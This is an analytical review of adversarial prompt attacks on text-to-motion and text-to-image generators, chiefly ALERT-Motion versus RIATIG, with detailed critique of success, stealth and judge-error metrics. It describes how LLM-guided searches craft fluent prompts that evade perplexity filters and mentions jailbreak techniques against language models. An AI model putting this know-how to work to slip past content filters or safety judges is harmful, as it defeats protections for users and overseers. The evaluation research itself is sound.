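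TMR is less reliable at fine distinctions. Petrovich and colleagues picked 100 test motions whose descriptions were as different as possible. TMR ranked the right motion first for 47% of these descriptions and in the top ten for 86%. Among all 4,380 test motions, it ranked the right one first for less than 6% of descriptions, partly because many descriptions are near duplicates. I expect its scores to guide a search well at first and less well as the candidates approach the target.

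These figures also measure how well TMR matches text with motion, but ALERT-Motion uses TMR to compare two motions, which the model was not directly trained to do.

Miao and colleagues took their main targets from the first 20 of those 100 motions. This helps the attack because the encoder rarely has to distinguish between two similar targets.

Luck also affects the scores, because the published algorithm scores each prompt on only one clip. The prompt with the highest of several hundred scores will usually do somewhat worse when the attacker tries it again. Running the best few prompts several times before choosing one would reduce the effect of luck. Liu and colleagues similarly tested RIATIG's finished prompts by running each one through the image model ten times, and the target caption ranked in the top three every time.

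### Settings and number of queries

Miao and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model, with 50 iterations and 20 prompts per set. The limit of 0.4 on text similarity doesn't steer the search, because the LLM receives scores only for the motions. The limit also excluded few prompts, as the finished prompts' similarity to the target prompt averaged less than 0.1. The exact meaning of 0.4 is unclear because the paper names two different text encoders for calculating similarity.

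The paper doesn't give the number of queries, but we can estimate it from the settings. Only refined prompts go to the motion model, so the total is 20 times the number of refinement steps. In the formulas above, every value of $k$ has one refinement and one update, so 50 iterations take $50 \times 20 = 1{,}000$ queries. The pseudocode refines when $k$ is odd and updates when $k$ is even, so 50 iterations include only 25 refinements and take $25 \times 20 = 500$ queries.

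The pseudocode can't be quite right as printed, because at $k=1$ it produces $S_2$, and at $k=2$ it updates $S_4$, which doesn't exist yet. Probably $k$ counts whole rounds in the formulas and half-rounds in the loop. Whichever it counts, the program never scores the prompts from the last update, so that update is wasted. Anyone who needs the exact budget can check the code, which has been public since February 2025 according to ecosyste.ms' *alert-motion* (2025).

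RIATIG's starting population alone takes 300 queries. A budget of 500 would leave enough for four generations of 50 queries each, and a budget of 1,000 would leave enough for fourteen, before counting the extra queries that measure each word's importance. ALERT-Motion can start using its scores to guide its search after 20 queries.

The search also needs 51 or 101 LLM calls if one call handles a whole set of prompts, or 526 or 1,051 if each prompt gets a separate call. The outline of the refinement instruction refers to a single prompt, which suggests separate calls. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) notes that some hybrid methods call the LLM only at selected points because repeated calls are expensive.

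### One round, starting from the floor

The example below uses four prompts instead of 20. They are short phrases about sitting on the floor, taken from the paper's diagram of the three steps, but the target and all the scores are made up. Suppose the target is a clip of a person lying down.

The starting prompt is "sit on the floor". Expansion turns it into phrases such as "lounge close to the carpet" and "nestle near the surface". Suppose it also produces "the ground is solid support", which describes the ground and contains no movement. Refinement rewrites this as "rest on solid ground". The program then sends the refined prompts to the motion model and scores the clips:

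| Refined prompt | Similarity to the target motion |
|---|---|
| stay beside the floor | 0.41 |
| nestle near the surface | 0.48 |
| lounge close to the carpet | 0.57 |
| rest on solid ground | 0.63 |

The LLM receives this list with the update instruction and writes "rest amidst the ground" and "lodge adjacent to the floor". The first keeps the verb of the best prompt. The second is closer to the worst prompt, but the procedure doesn't prevent the LLM from using a query on it. If refinement leaves both unchanged and they score 0.66 and 0.44, "rest amidst the ground" becomes the best prompt so far.

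This prompt is odd but readable. In the same diagram, RIATIG's rules delete a letter from "sit on the floor" to get "it on the floor", and add letters to get "sit on the flooran". Its crossover cuts up "it on the floor" and "through some thing" and joins the pieces.

A low text-similarity score would not make this a real attack, because "rest on solid ground" describes lying down fairly accurately. The same applies to the two descriptions of a kick.

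### How much of this is a genetic algorithm?

ALERT-Motion has most of the parts of a genetic algorithm. The expansion step is mutation, because it varies a single parent prompt, and the update step is crossover, because it combines several. The refinement step is also mutation if the LLM rewrites the prompts one at a time. Miao and colleagues instruct the LLM to perform crossover in the update step, although they present their method as an alternative to predefined operations.

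Earlier work unrelated to attacks had already used LLMs for these operations. In *EvoPrompt*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to improve instructions for language models. They argued that ordinary genetic operators make a sentence less coherent because they change words independently, and that an LLM can combine two prompts and keep the result readable.

| Part | RIATIG | EvoPrompt (genetic version) | ALERT-Motion |
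|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 300 rule-made variants of one sentence | Prompts by people and by an LLM | LLM-written variants of one sentence |
| Score | Similarity of two pictures | Performance on a set of test tasks | Similarity of two motions |
| Choice of parents | Code draws from the best 25 | Code draws in proportion to score | LLM receives all the prompts and scores |
| Crossover | Code joins parts of two sentences | LLM | LLM, in the update step |
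| Mutation | Code applies fixed edits | LLM | LLM, in expansion and refinement |
| Next set | 50 new sentences | Best half of the old and new prompts together | Whatever the LLM returns |

The main change from RIATIG is that an LLM performs the edits and draws on more knowledge of language. RIATIG's word vectors and language model also supply some of this knowledge, but only for one word at a time, whereas an LLM can rewrite the verb, its object and the word order together. Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, call variation "intelligent" when it draws on knowledge from outside the parents. In the floor example, the LLM adds "rest" and "lounge", which are not in the starting prompt, from what it has learned about words for being on the ground.

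Some methods use an LLM for only some of their edits. *ReflectivePrompt* (2025) describes one called Plum, which adds, deletes, swaps or rephrases words and phrases in a prompt and uses an LLM only for the rephrasing.

ALERT-Motion differs from EvoPrompt mainly in how it selects prompts. According to *PathWise* (2026), LLM-based evolutionary methods typically use the LLM to write candidates, while separate code evaluates them and updates the population. The search loop in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), for example, draws parents from the best fifth of the pool and gives any unreadable output a score of zero. ALERT-Motion's code computes the scores but keeps every prompt between rounds, so the LLM must choose parents from the full list.

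*Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) warns that smaller LLMs often damage whole prompts when they perform mutation and crossover on them, and that selection can filter out the failures if the search budget is large enough. ALERT-Motion has no such filter. Its LLM does appear to make some use of the scores, since first-place matches fell from 6 to 3 out of 20 when Miao and colleagues replaced the update step with a random one. A version that also kept the best prompts in the working set would be easy to build and might well do better.

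### What the LLM knows about movement

Miao and colleagues attribute much of their method's success to what LLMs know about human motion. *How Much Do Large Language Models Know about Human Motion?* (Li, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) tested this knowledge with 20 instructions, such as looking down to check a watch. Each LLM wrote a step-by-step plan of the movement, then chose a position for every body part at each step. Software turned the positions into an animation.

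Human judges gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a close relative of the model in ALERT-Motion, 3.50 out of 5 for its plans, compared with 4.68 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the right position for a body part 67% of the time with the most helpful prompting method, but 22% of the time when it had to choose from all the positions at once. Its finished animations scored 2.14 out of 5, while animations made from positions chosen by people scored 4.57.

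An attacker probably doesn't need the LLM to be good at positioning body parts, its weaker skill, because the motion model does that in ALERT-Motion. The LLM has to match words with the movements people associate with them. This is closer to the planning task, where even GPT-3.5-turbo did reasonably well. The stronger models in the test wrote better plans, so replacing GPT-3.5 with a newer model might improve the attack, although better plans don't guarantee better adversarial prompts.

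### Is it an autonomous agent?

Miao and colleagues describe the LLM as an autonomous agent and borrow the terms "state" and "action" from reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses an action based on the current state and the environment determines the next state. In ALERT-Motion's transition formula, the LLM has the environment's role, because the actions are the instructions and the LLM produces the next state from them. A fixed schedule determines the action, alternating between refinement and update regardless of the scores.

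"Automated search with an LLM as editor" would be a more accurate description than "autonomous". The LLM is autonomous in the sense that it chooses which prompts to combine and how, and nobody edits the prompts by hand or defines the permitted edits. But it can't decide to skip refinement, retest a promising prompt, go back to an earlier set or stop when the match is good enough. It also has no tools to choose from, since the program makes every call to the motion model and the encoder.

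*EvoX* (2026) adapts the search strategy itself during the run, including which candidates to modify, what kind of change to request and which other candidates to show the LLM as inspiration. A prompt attack built this way could switch from small edits to complete rewrites when its scores stopped rising, whereas ALERT-Motion would keep alternating the same two instructions until its iterations ran out.

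## How are attack success and stealth measured?

A targeted attack has to produce the chosen output from a prompt that doesn't reveal it to a reader. Researchers measure the output mostly with tools from ordinary image and motion generation, and the prompt with tools from language processing. These tools were not designed for outputs and prompts that a search has optimised to score well on them.

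### R-precision

R-precision starts from the generated output and ranks a fixed list of descriptions by how well they fit it. The list contains the target prompt and a number of wrong descriptions. For $n$ attacks,

$$R\text{-}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\text{rank}_i \le k],$$

where $\text{rank}_i$ is the position of the $i$-th target prompt in its list. If four attacks put their target prompts in positions 1, 2, 5 and 12, then R-1 is 1/4, R-3 is 2/4 and R-10 is 3/4.

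The score expected from guessing depends on the length of the candidate list, because a random ordering of $N$ descriptions puts the right one in the top $k$ with probability $k/N$. Miao and colleagues use 20 candidates, so guessing gives an R-1 of 1/20 and an R-10 of 10/20. The usual protocol for motion, described in *From Diffusion to Flow* (2026), uses 32 candidates, and Liu and colleagues use 100 for images.

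| Candidates | R-1 by guessing | R-3 by guessing | R-10 by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| 32 | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 10% |

An R-10 of 14/20 may therefore sound better than it is. Guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

Mistakes by the motion model and the ranking model also put a ceiling on R-1. When Miao and colleagues gave MLD the plain target prompts, R-1 was only 8/20, so an attack that scored 8/20 would have done as well as the plain prompts.

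A high rank shows only that the other descriptions fit worse. For a picture of a harbour with one small grey boat, "a large red and white boat floating on top of a lake" could rank first if the other 99 captions describe kitchens and buses. For motion, the ranking may also disagree with human judgement. In *DiMo* (2026), motions from two generators scored higher on R-precision than real recordings, but human raters thought the real recordings matched the text best. The paper suggests that a high R-precision may largely mean that a motion resembles the training data.

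Some services return no image when a filter blocks the prompt. *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* scores these cases as zero, so its R-precision reflects both whether the prompt passes the filter and whether the image matches the target.

### Distances between embeddings

RIATIG also uses its fitness score, the CLIP similarity between the generated image and the target image, to measure success. If the two image embeddings were (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine similarity would be $(3\cdot4 + 4\cdot3)/(5\cdot5) = 0.96$. Two unrelated photographs rarely score near zero, so the scale has no natural threshold for success. To interpret a score, a reader needs the scores of the plain prompt and an unrelated prompt for comparison.

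A variant compares the generated image with the target prompt instead of a target image. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) averages this similarity over successful prompts only. An attack that works on 10 targets out of 100 with an average of 0.30 would then score higher than one that works on 90 with an average of 0.28.

Multimodal distance, which *OMG* (2026) lists as "matching score", is the average Euclidean distance between the embedding $m_i$ of each motion and the embedding $t_i$ of its description:

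$$d_{MM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert m_i - t_i \rVert_2 .$$

A motion at (1, 2) and a description at (4, 6) are 5 apart. If a second pair is 3 apart, the multimodal distance is the average, 4. In an attack, $t_i$ has to be the target prompt. If it were the adversarial prompt, an attack would score best when it failed and the model generated the motion that the adversarial prompt literally describes.

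### FID from twenty clips

FID compares a whole set of generated outputs with a set of real ones:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average feature vectors of the real and generated sets, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the real set has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the generated set has mean 3 and standard deviation 3, FID is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$.

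*MUGEN* (2026) explains that FID measures whether the generated set as a whole lies in the same region as real motion. It doesn't measure whether any particular attack hit its target. If an attacker wants 20 different motions and gets exactly those 20, but each from the wrong prompt, FID is zero even though every attack has failed.

Miao and colleagues computed FID from only 20 motions. Two random samples of 20 from the same population have different averages, and the expected squared distance between those averages is a tenth of the features' total variance. The covariance estimate is worse because motion features have hundreds of dimensions, but 20 samples can vary around their average in at most 19 directions. The estimated variance in every other direction is zero.

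The effect seems to show in the baseline, where motions from the plain target prompts had an FID between 4.0 and 6.0, against 0.141 for T2M-GPT. Differences between the models probably don't explain a gap of 30 times or more. By comparison, the reference sets in *SneakyPrompt* (2023), an attack on the filters of image generators, contain at least 1,000 images each.

### Attack success rate and bypass rate

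An attacker who wants any output of a forbidden kind has no single target to compare with. Researchers then use a classifier, or "judge", to decide which outputs count. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, studied attacks on language models, but their formula for the attack success rate (ASR) also fits images:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\big].$$

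The judge $J$ returns 1 if the output $y_{it}$ from attempt $t$ fulfils the goal $q_i$, and $K$ is the number of attempts per goal. The formula counts the goals with at least one successful output. If an attacker tries ten goals five times each, and four goals produce one successful output apiece, the ASR is 40%, even though only 8% of the outputs succeeded.

The rule for combining attempts can affect the measured success rate as much as the attack does. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) generated two images per prompt and counted a success if its detector flagged at least one. *InGuard* (2026) reports that another prompt set, Six-CD, keeps a prompt only if at least four of five generated images are unsafe. A prompt that works half the time would have a 75% chance of passing the two-image test and a 19% chance of passing the five-image test.

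*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection* defines the filter bypass rate as the number of prompts that get past a filter divided by the number tested. *SneakyPrompt* counts only prompts that pass and still produce the intended kind of picture, and divides by the number of queries. If an attacker sends 100 prompts once each, 80 pass, and 30 of those produce the intended kind of picture, the rate is 80% under the first definition and 30% under the second. The first definition would also count a harmless prompt, such as a sentence about the weather, as a bypass.

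### Working once and working again

A search stops when a prompt has worked once, but the generator starts from new noise the next time. If a prompt works with probability $p$ on each independent try, the probability that it works at least once in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^K .$$

If a prompt produces the target output with probability $p = 0.3$ on each independent try, the chance of getting that output at least once in ten tries is 97%. Somebody who reuses the prompt will still get the output only three times in ten on average.

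*Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (2023) measures reuse directly by resending each successful prompt ten times and calculating its pass rate. Only some prompts passed the filter every time. Liu and colleagues similarly rerun each RIATIG prompt ten times to test the output.

The one-time rate measures how often a search finds a successful adversarial prompt, and the reuse rate measures how reliably that prompt works again. *SneakyPrompt* doesn't report query counts for reuse because they apply only to the search.

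Repetition alone can produce high success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison of two attacks on language models in which one had 392 attempts per goal and the other had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to a language model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best published attack on that model had scored 88%, with about 50 attempts and a slightly different judge.

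### Measures of stealth

Adversarial similarity is the cosine similarity $s_{\text{text}}$ from the targeted problem. Embeddings at right angles score 0, and Miao and colleagues' limit of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. *Unified Prompt Attack* states the measure's underlying assumption that a prompt less similar to the target is more likely to evade detection.

Low similarity to the target prompt doesn't show that an attack prompt will pass a filter, because the filter has no access to the target prompt. If the target is a plain sentence about a boat, a string of invented letters may be very far from it and still fail a spelling check. A prompt could also move away from one forbidden subject and toward another. The boat sentence has a similarity of 1 to itself, yet a safety filter would have no reason to block it.

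Prompts that fail to produce the target can also score well on this measure, because it is easy to find an unrelated sentence if it doesn't have to succeed as an attack. The homoglyph prompts in Liu and colleagues' tests had the lowest similarity of all but never produced the target.

Perplexity measures how unexpected each token of a text is, given the tokens before it:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

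Liu et al. and Miao et al. both take the probabilities $q$ from GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. If GPT-2 gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. In a ten-token prompt, replacing one token with something that has a probability of one in a million, such as a stray surname, raises the perplexity to about 135. In a 40-token prompt, the same surname raises it only to about 64, so an attacker can hide an odd word by adding ordinary text.

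Perplexity values from different papers are hard to compare. For I2P, a collection of risky image prompts, *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) reports a mean of 505, while *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports 2,587. The two papers must have used different language models, averaging methods or selections of prompts.

A more direct test is to run a filter and count how many attack prompts it flags. A filter can catch every attack by blocking everything, so this count should be reported with the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary prompts that the filter also blocks. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (2026) uses 735 real user prompts to set its perplexity threshold so that the filter wrongly flags 1% or 5% of them.

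Researchers can also ask people which prompts look suspicious. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Miao and colleagues include human judgement among their stealth measures.

### What filters and people notice

A perplexity filter is likely to catch prompts with high perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. It also notes that one threshold may not suit prompts on different topics. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* similarly states that natural wording removes the extreme perplexity that makes random strings trivial to detect.

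A prompt with low perplexity can still be ungrammatical or strange. When Liu and colleagues ran RIATIG's relatively fluent prompts through the grammar checker Grammarly, only 20% passed. One that passed was "a fruit stand display with bananas and starlit skies", which is grammatical but strange.

Ordinary prompts can score worse than attack prompts on tests for gibberish and perplexity. In *Erased but Exploitable*, a gibberish detector flagged 51% of the original I2P prompts but only 26% to 33% of the attack prompts. Miao and colleagues' plain motion descriptions had a perplexity of 391, higher than that of their attack prompts, so a perplexity limit that admitted the plain descriptions would also admit the attacks.

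Getting past a content filter is poor evidence that a prompt is stealthy if the filter is inaccurate. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025) tested two text filters on adversarial image prompts, and both the commercial service Azure AI Content Safety and an open classifier averaged about 65% accuracy. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unsafe prompts, Azure would have flagged 99% of the harmless prompts and the open classifier 91%.

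Evidence on whether people notice attacks comes mainly from studies of language models. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 participants tried to pick out the tampered text from five options. The tampered text contained hidden triggers that had already evaded a perplexity-based defence. Participants did worse than guessing when the trigger was the topic of the text. They found the trigger more easily when it was an added sentence that didn't match the subject and style of the rest, and rewriting the sentence to match only partly fixed this. People therefore seem to notice mismatches that a perplexity-based defence misses.

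*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), by contrast, studies toxic phrases whose typography is altered to make them look harmless to an LLM moderator, though people may still be able to read them. Researchers who claim stealth should therefore state whom or what the prompt is meant to fool. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the same model outputs with a perplexity filter and with 16 annotators who knew the possible attacks. The same test could be used on image or motion prompts. These studies deal with perplexity and readability, so the link between low adversarial similarity and detection remains an assumption.

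For motion tools, the bigger problem is probably that a fluent prompt can still look out of place. To produce a clip of somebody swimming freestyle, ALERT-Motion uses a prompt about being "captivated by the graceful and effortless motions of the sea creatures" at an aquarium. GPT-2 would score this as fluent because it was trained on general web text. But users of animation tools normally write something like "a person swims", so a reviewer could well be suspicious of a prompt that reads like a diary entry. Perplexity from a language model trained on motion descriptions would be more relevant.

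### Judges that make mistakes

The success rate also depends on the judge's errors. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three image safety classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's checker matched the human labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from earlier research on 73.5%, and a commercial moderation service on 89.2%.

The errors are larger when the harm isn't obvious from the picture. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected images such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. Five dedicated safety detectors caught 1.6% to 44% of 500 such images and wrongly flagged 0% to 5.5% of 200 harmless ones. A study that used one of these detectors as its judge would miss most successful attacks of this kind.

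Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors distort a comparison. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate for single attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If it accepts 90% of successes and 30% of failures for one model, the measured rate is 60%. With 76% and 16% for the other, it is 46%. The models look different only because the judge makes different mistakes on them.

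Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of attacks. In *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), a prompt-writing method that scored well on a nudity detector came last on two other image classifiers. When Nguyen and colleagues tested language models, translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time if every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% of the time under an LLM judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the answers had only translated the request back into English.

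Repeated attempts make false positives more likely. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failures, an attack that never works has an 87% chance of being counted as successful at least once in 100 tries. A search guided by the same judge makes the problem worse still, because it keeps and builds on the candidates that the judge scores too highly.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend separating the final judge from the scorer that guides the attack. Liu and colleagues did this by using a separate model, ViLT, to rank the captions. Miao and colleagues used an evaluator older than TMR in their main test of ALERT-Motion. They repeated the evaluation with TMR to show that the choice of evaluator didn't matter, but this is weak support because TMR is the encoder the search had optimised against. Even separate encoders can make the same errors if they learned from the same motions, so human ratings of a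 sample of clips would be a useful check.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) argue in *JailbreakDiffBench* that the lack of standardised evaluation makes it hard to assess how robust image models are. At a minimum, a comparison of two attacks should use the same victim model with the same generation settings. MDM with 100 denoising steps is a different victim from MDM with 1,000, so Miao and colleagues are right to report them separately.

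The attacks should also use the same targets, starting prompts and lists of wrong descriptions, with enough targets to measure the difference between attacks. An R-1 of 6/20 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15% to 52%, so a lead of one or two targets is very weak evidence that one attack is better. Repeating the whole search and rerunning each finished prompt would show how much of a lead is due to chance.

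Equal query budgets matter because an attack can succeed more often just by making more attempts. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that hides a request in a fictional story with one that keeps rewording it. When the story attack got one answer per goal and the rewording attack got up to 25, they succeeded on 32% and 64% of goals, respectively. With at most five answers each, the story attack succeeded on 66% and the rewording attack on 16%. The rewording attack had also been cut from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. Plotting success against the number of queries would avoid having to choose a single budget. Calls to a helper LLM belong in a separate count because they cost money but reveal nothing about the victim model.

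An attack should be compared with a baseline that has the same query budget but does no search. For jailbreaks, the baseline can be the unmodified request, sent repeatedly. For targeted attacks, the plain target prompt breaks the stealth limit, so a better baseline is a set of unrelated sentences that an LLM writes without seeing any scores. If the best of 500 such sentences does nearly as well as the attack, the feedback adds little.

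Comparing the two attacks requires a common scorer that neither used during its search and a common stealth limit, measured with the same text encoder or with the same filter at the same false-positive rate. Separate averages for success and stealth can hide that the successful prompts are the conspicuous ones. Suppose one attack hits 15 of 20 targets, but only 5 of those prompts stay within the stealth limit, while another hits 9 targets, with 8 of those prompts within the limit. The second attack is better at the targeted problem because more of its prompts both succeed and stay within the limit.

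## Which kind of search does better against text-to-motion models?

In the only direct comparison so far, ALERT-Motion's LLM-driven search produced the target motion slightly more often than RIATIG's rule-based search, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. ALERT-Motion's prompts were much more fluent. Miao and colleagues, who developed ALERT-Motion, ran the comparison. The August 2024 preprint of their paper includes a test on 100 targets, while the AAAI conference version includes the ablations (tests with one part of the method removed) and a trial with a second LLM.

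The comparison also includes macaronic prompting, Millière's technique of joining pieces of words from several languages. For the target "a person swam in free style", the macaronic prompt is "a personnepersona ams in frelibre estilostile". RIATIG and macaronic prompting were designed for images. Miao and colleagues adapted them to motion but don't give details of the changes or report how many queries they allowed RIATIG.

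### The test on 100 targets

The targets are the 100 dissimilar motions that Petrovich and colleagues picked to test TMR. Miao and colleagues attacked these motions in five sets of 20. The R columns below give the number of successes out of 100.

| Prompts | R-1 | R-2 | R-3 | R-5 | R-10 | FID | Multimodal distance | Perplexity | Adversarial similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain target prompts | 54 | 66 | 76 | 85 | 95 | 0.92 | 3.46 | 328 | – |
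| ALERT-Motion | 27 | 41 | 50 | 67 | 88 | 4.17 | 5.68 | 120 | 0.08 |
| RIATIG | 22 | 32 | 42 | 66 | 85 | 7.41 | 6.10 | 1,390 | 0.12 |
| Macaronic prompts | 20 | 32 | 44 | 65 | 86 | 8.37 | 5.99 | 2,571 | 0.49 |
| Guessing | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 50 | – | – | – | – |

All three attacks do far better than guessing, so odd text can clearly steer motion models. ALERT-Motion succeeds most often of the three at every rank, but at R-1 it succeeds only half as often as the plain prompts.

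Neither version of the paper includes a significance test. A simple two-proportion test on the published R-1 counts, which is not Miao and colleagues' own calculation, gives

$$z = \frac{0.27 - 0.22}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.245 \times 0.755 / 100}} \approx 0.8,$$

where 0.245 is the success rate of the two attacks combined. If the attacks were equally good, a gap of at least this size would appear about 41% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7 points in RIATIG's favour to 17 points in ALERT-Motion's. The lead over macaronic prompts, 27 against 20, is also within chance ($z \approx 1.2$). The gap between ALERT-Motion and the plain prompts is not ($z \approx 3.9$).

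This test assumes that the two attacks had separate targets, but both had the same 100. A paired test would be more appropriate, though it needs the result for each target, and only the totals are public. It probably wouldn't change the conclusion. Even if ALERT-Motion hit all 22 targets that RIATIG hit and five more, which is the case most favourable to ALERT-Motion, an exact paired test would give a p-value of about 0.06. If the true rates are 27% and 22%, a study would need roughly 1,200 targets per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

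The fluency gap is much larger. RIATIG's perplexity is nearly 12 times ALERT-Motion's, and that of the macaronic prompts is more than 21 times as high. The gap also holds across all five sets. ALERT-Motion's perplexity averaged 119.6 with a standard deviation of 10.5, and RIATIG's averaged 1,390 with a standard deviation of 373. With only five sets, none can lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, so RIATIG's most fluent set must have averaged above 640 and ALERT-Motion's least fluent set below 141.

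ALERT-Motion's prompts also have lower perplexity than the plain descriptions, probably in part because they are longer. The description "A person swam in free style" has six words, which gives GPT-2 little context for predicting the next word, while ALERT-Motion's prompt for the same target has 19. RIATIG's prompt for this target has 16 words, so length is unlikely to explain the gap between ALERT-Motion and RIATIG.

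The difference in adversarial similarity between ALERT-Motion and RIATIG matters little, since 0.08 and 0.12 are both far below the limit of 0.4. The macaronic prompts average 0.49, so many of them must break the stealth constraint, and any successes among those would not count as solutions to the targeted problem. Miao and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 successful macaronic prompts stayed within the limit, but they acknowledge that these prompts are too close to the target sentences to be practical.

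ALERT-Motion's advantage is clearer in FID than in R-precision. Its motions as a group are closer to real ones, perhaps because fluent text is more like the descriptions that the models were trained on. But the size of the FID values means little with so few clips. For the plain prompts, FID averages 2.99 over the five sets of 20 motions but is 0.92 when calculated on all 100 together.

Miao and colleagues don't name the motion model in this test, but it was probably MLD. ALERT-Motion's R-3 averaged 10 out of 20 with a standard deviation of only 0.89, so no set can have scored the 13 or 14 that ALERT-Motion scored on MDM in the main test below. But the plain prompts' results don't match the earlier MLD results either, so some of the clips must be new, and the identification is uncertain.

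### Results on MLD and MDM

The main test used the first 20 of the 100 targets and attacked MLD, MDM with 100 denoising steps, and MDM with 1,000 steps. Two evaluators, TMR and the older text-and-motion encoder from the work that introduced HumanML3D, ranked the descriptions. All counts below are out of 20.

| Model | Prompts | R-1 | R-3 | R-10 | R-1 (TMR) | R-3 (TMR) | R-10 (TMR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
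| MLD | Plain | 8 | 13 | 16 | – | – | – |
| | ALERT-Motion | 6 | 9 | 19 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| | RIATIG | 4 | 11 | 17 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| | Macaronic | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| MDM, 100 steps | Plain | 7 | 15 | 20 | – | – | – |
| | ALERT-Motion | 7 | 14 | 19 | 7 | 15 | 17 |
| | RIATIG | 5 | 10 | 18 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| | Macaronic | 7 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| MDM, 1,000 steps | Plain | 8 | 12 | 19 | – | – | – |
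| | ALERT-Motion | 9 | 13 | 19 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| | RIATIG | 4 | 10 | 16 | 3 | 11 | 16 |
| | Macaronic | 3 | 8 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 15 |

With the older evaluator, ALERT-Motion has the best score of the three attacks in most cases. But on MLD, it comes last at R-3 with 9, while RIATIG leads with 11. It ties with macaronic prompts at R-1 on MDM with 100 steps, and with RIATIG at R-5 on MDM with 1,000 steps (14 each).

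ALERT-Motion's largest R-1 lead over RIATIG is 9 to 4, on MDM with 1,000 steps. This gives $z \approx 1.7$, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The evidence for a real advantage is somewhat stronger on MDM than on MLD, because ALERT-Motion leads at R-1, R-2 and R-3 with both numbers of steps. At R-2, it leads by 13 to 8 and by 12 to 7. But both results come from the same 20 targets, so the second adds less evidence than a test on new targets would. If the 100-target test was on MLD, nobody has yet checked the MDM result on a larger sample.

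ALERT-Motion sometimes matches or beats the plain prompts. On MDM with 1,000 steps, for example, it succeeds on 9 of 20 targets at R-1, and the plain prompts succeed on 8. But a difference of one target could easily be luck, and the search chooses from several hundred prompts and their clips, so this doesn't mean that a sentence about something else is a better way to ask for a motion.

It is also unclear which motions the attacks targeted. According to the experimental setup, the target motions come from HumanML3D, but a note to the results describes the clips from the plain prompts as the targets. If the note is right, many attacks on MLD had target clips that didn't match their own descriptions very well, since the evaluator ranked the correct description first for only 8 of the 20. An attack could then reproduce its target exactly and still count as a failure.

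The second evaluation is more favourable to ALERT-Motion, which has the most successes in 14 of 15 comparisons across three settings and five ranks. This is weak support, though, because TMR had also guided ALERT-Motion's search. RIATIG may have had the same advantage if the adapted version used TMR as its fitness score. The original form of macaronic prompting has no search that could benefit from this.

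The exception is R-10 on MLD, where ALERT-Motion comes last with 12, behind macaronic prompts with 13 and RIATIG with 16. Its R-5 is also 12, so the correct description ranked in the top five for 12 clips and in the bottom half for the other eight. The search seems to have failed completely on those eight, even as measured by the encoder that guided it.

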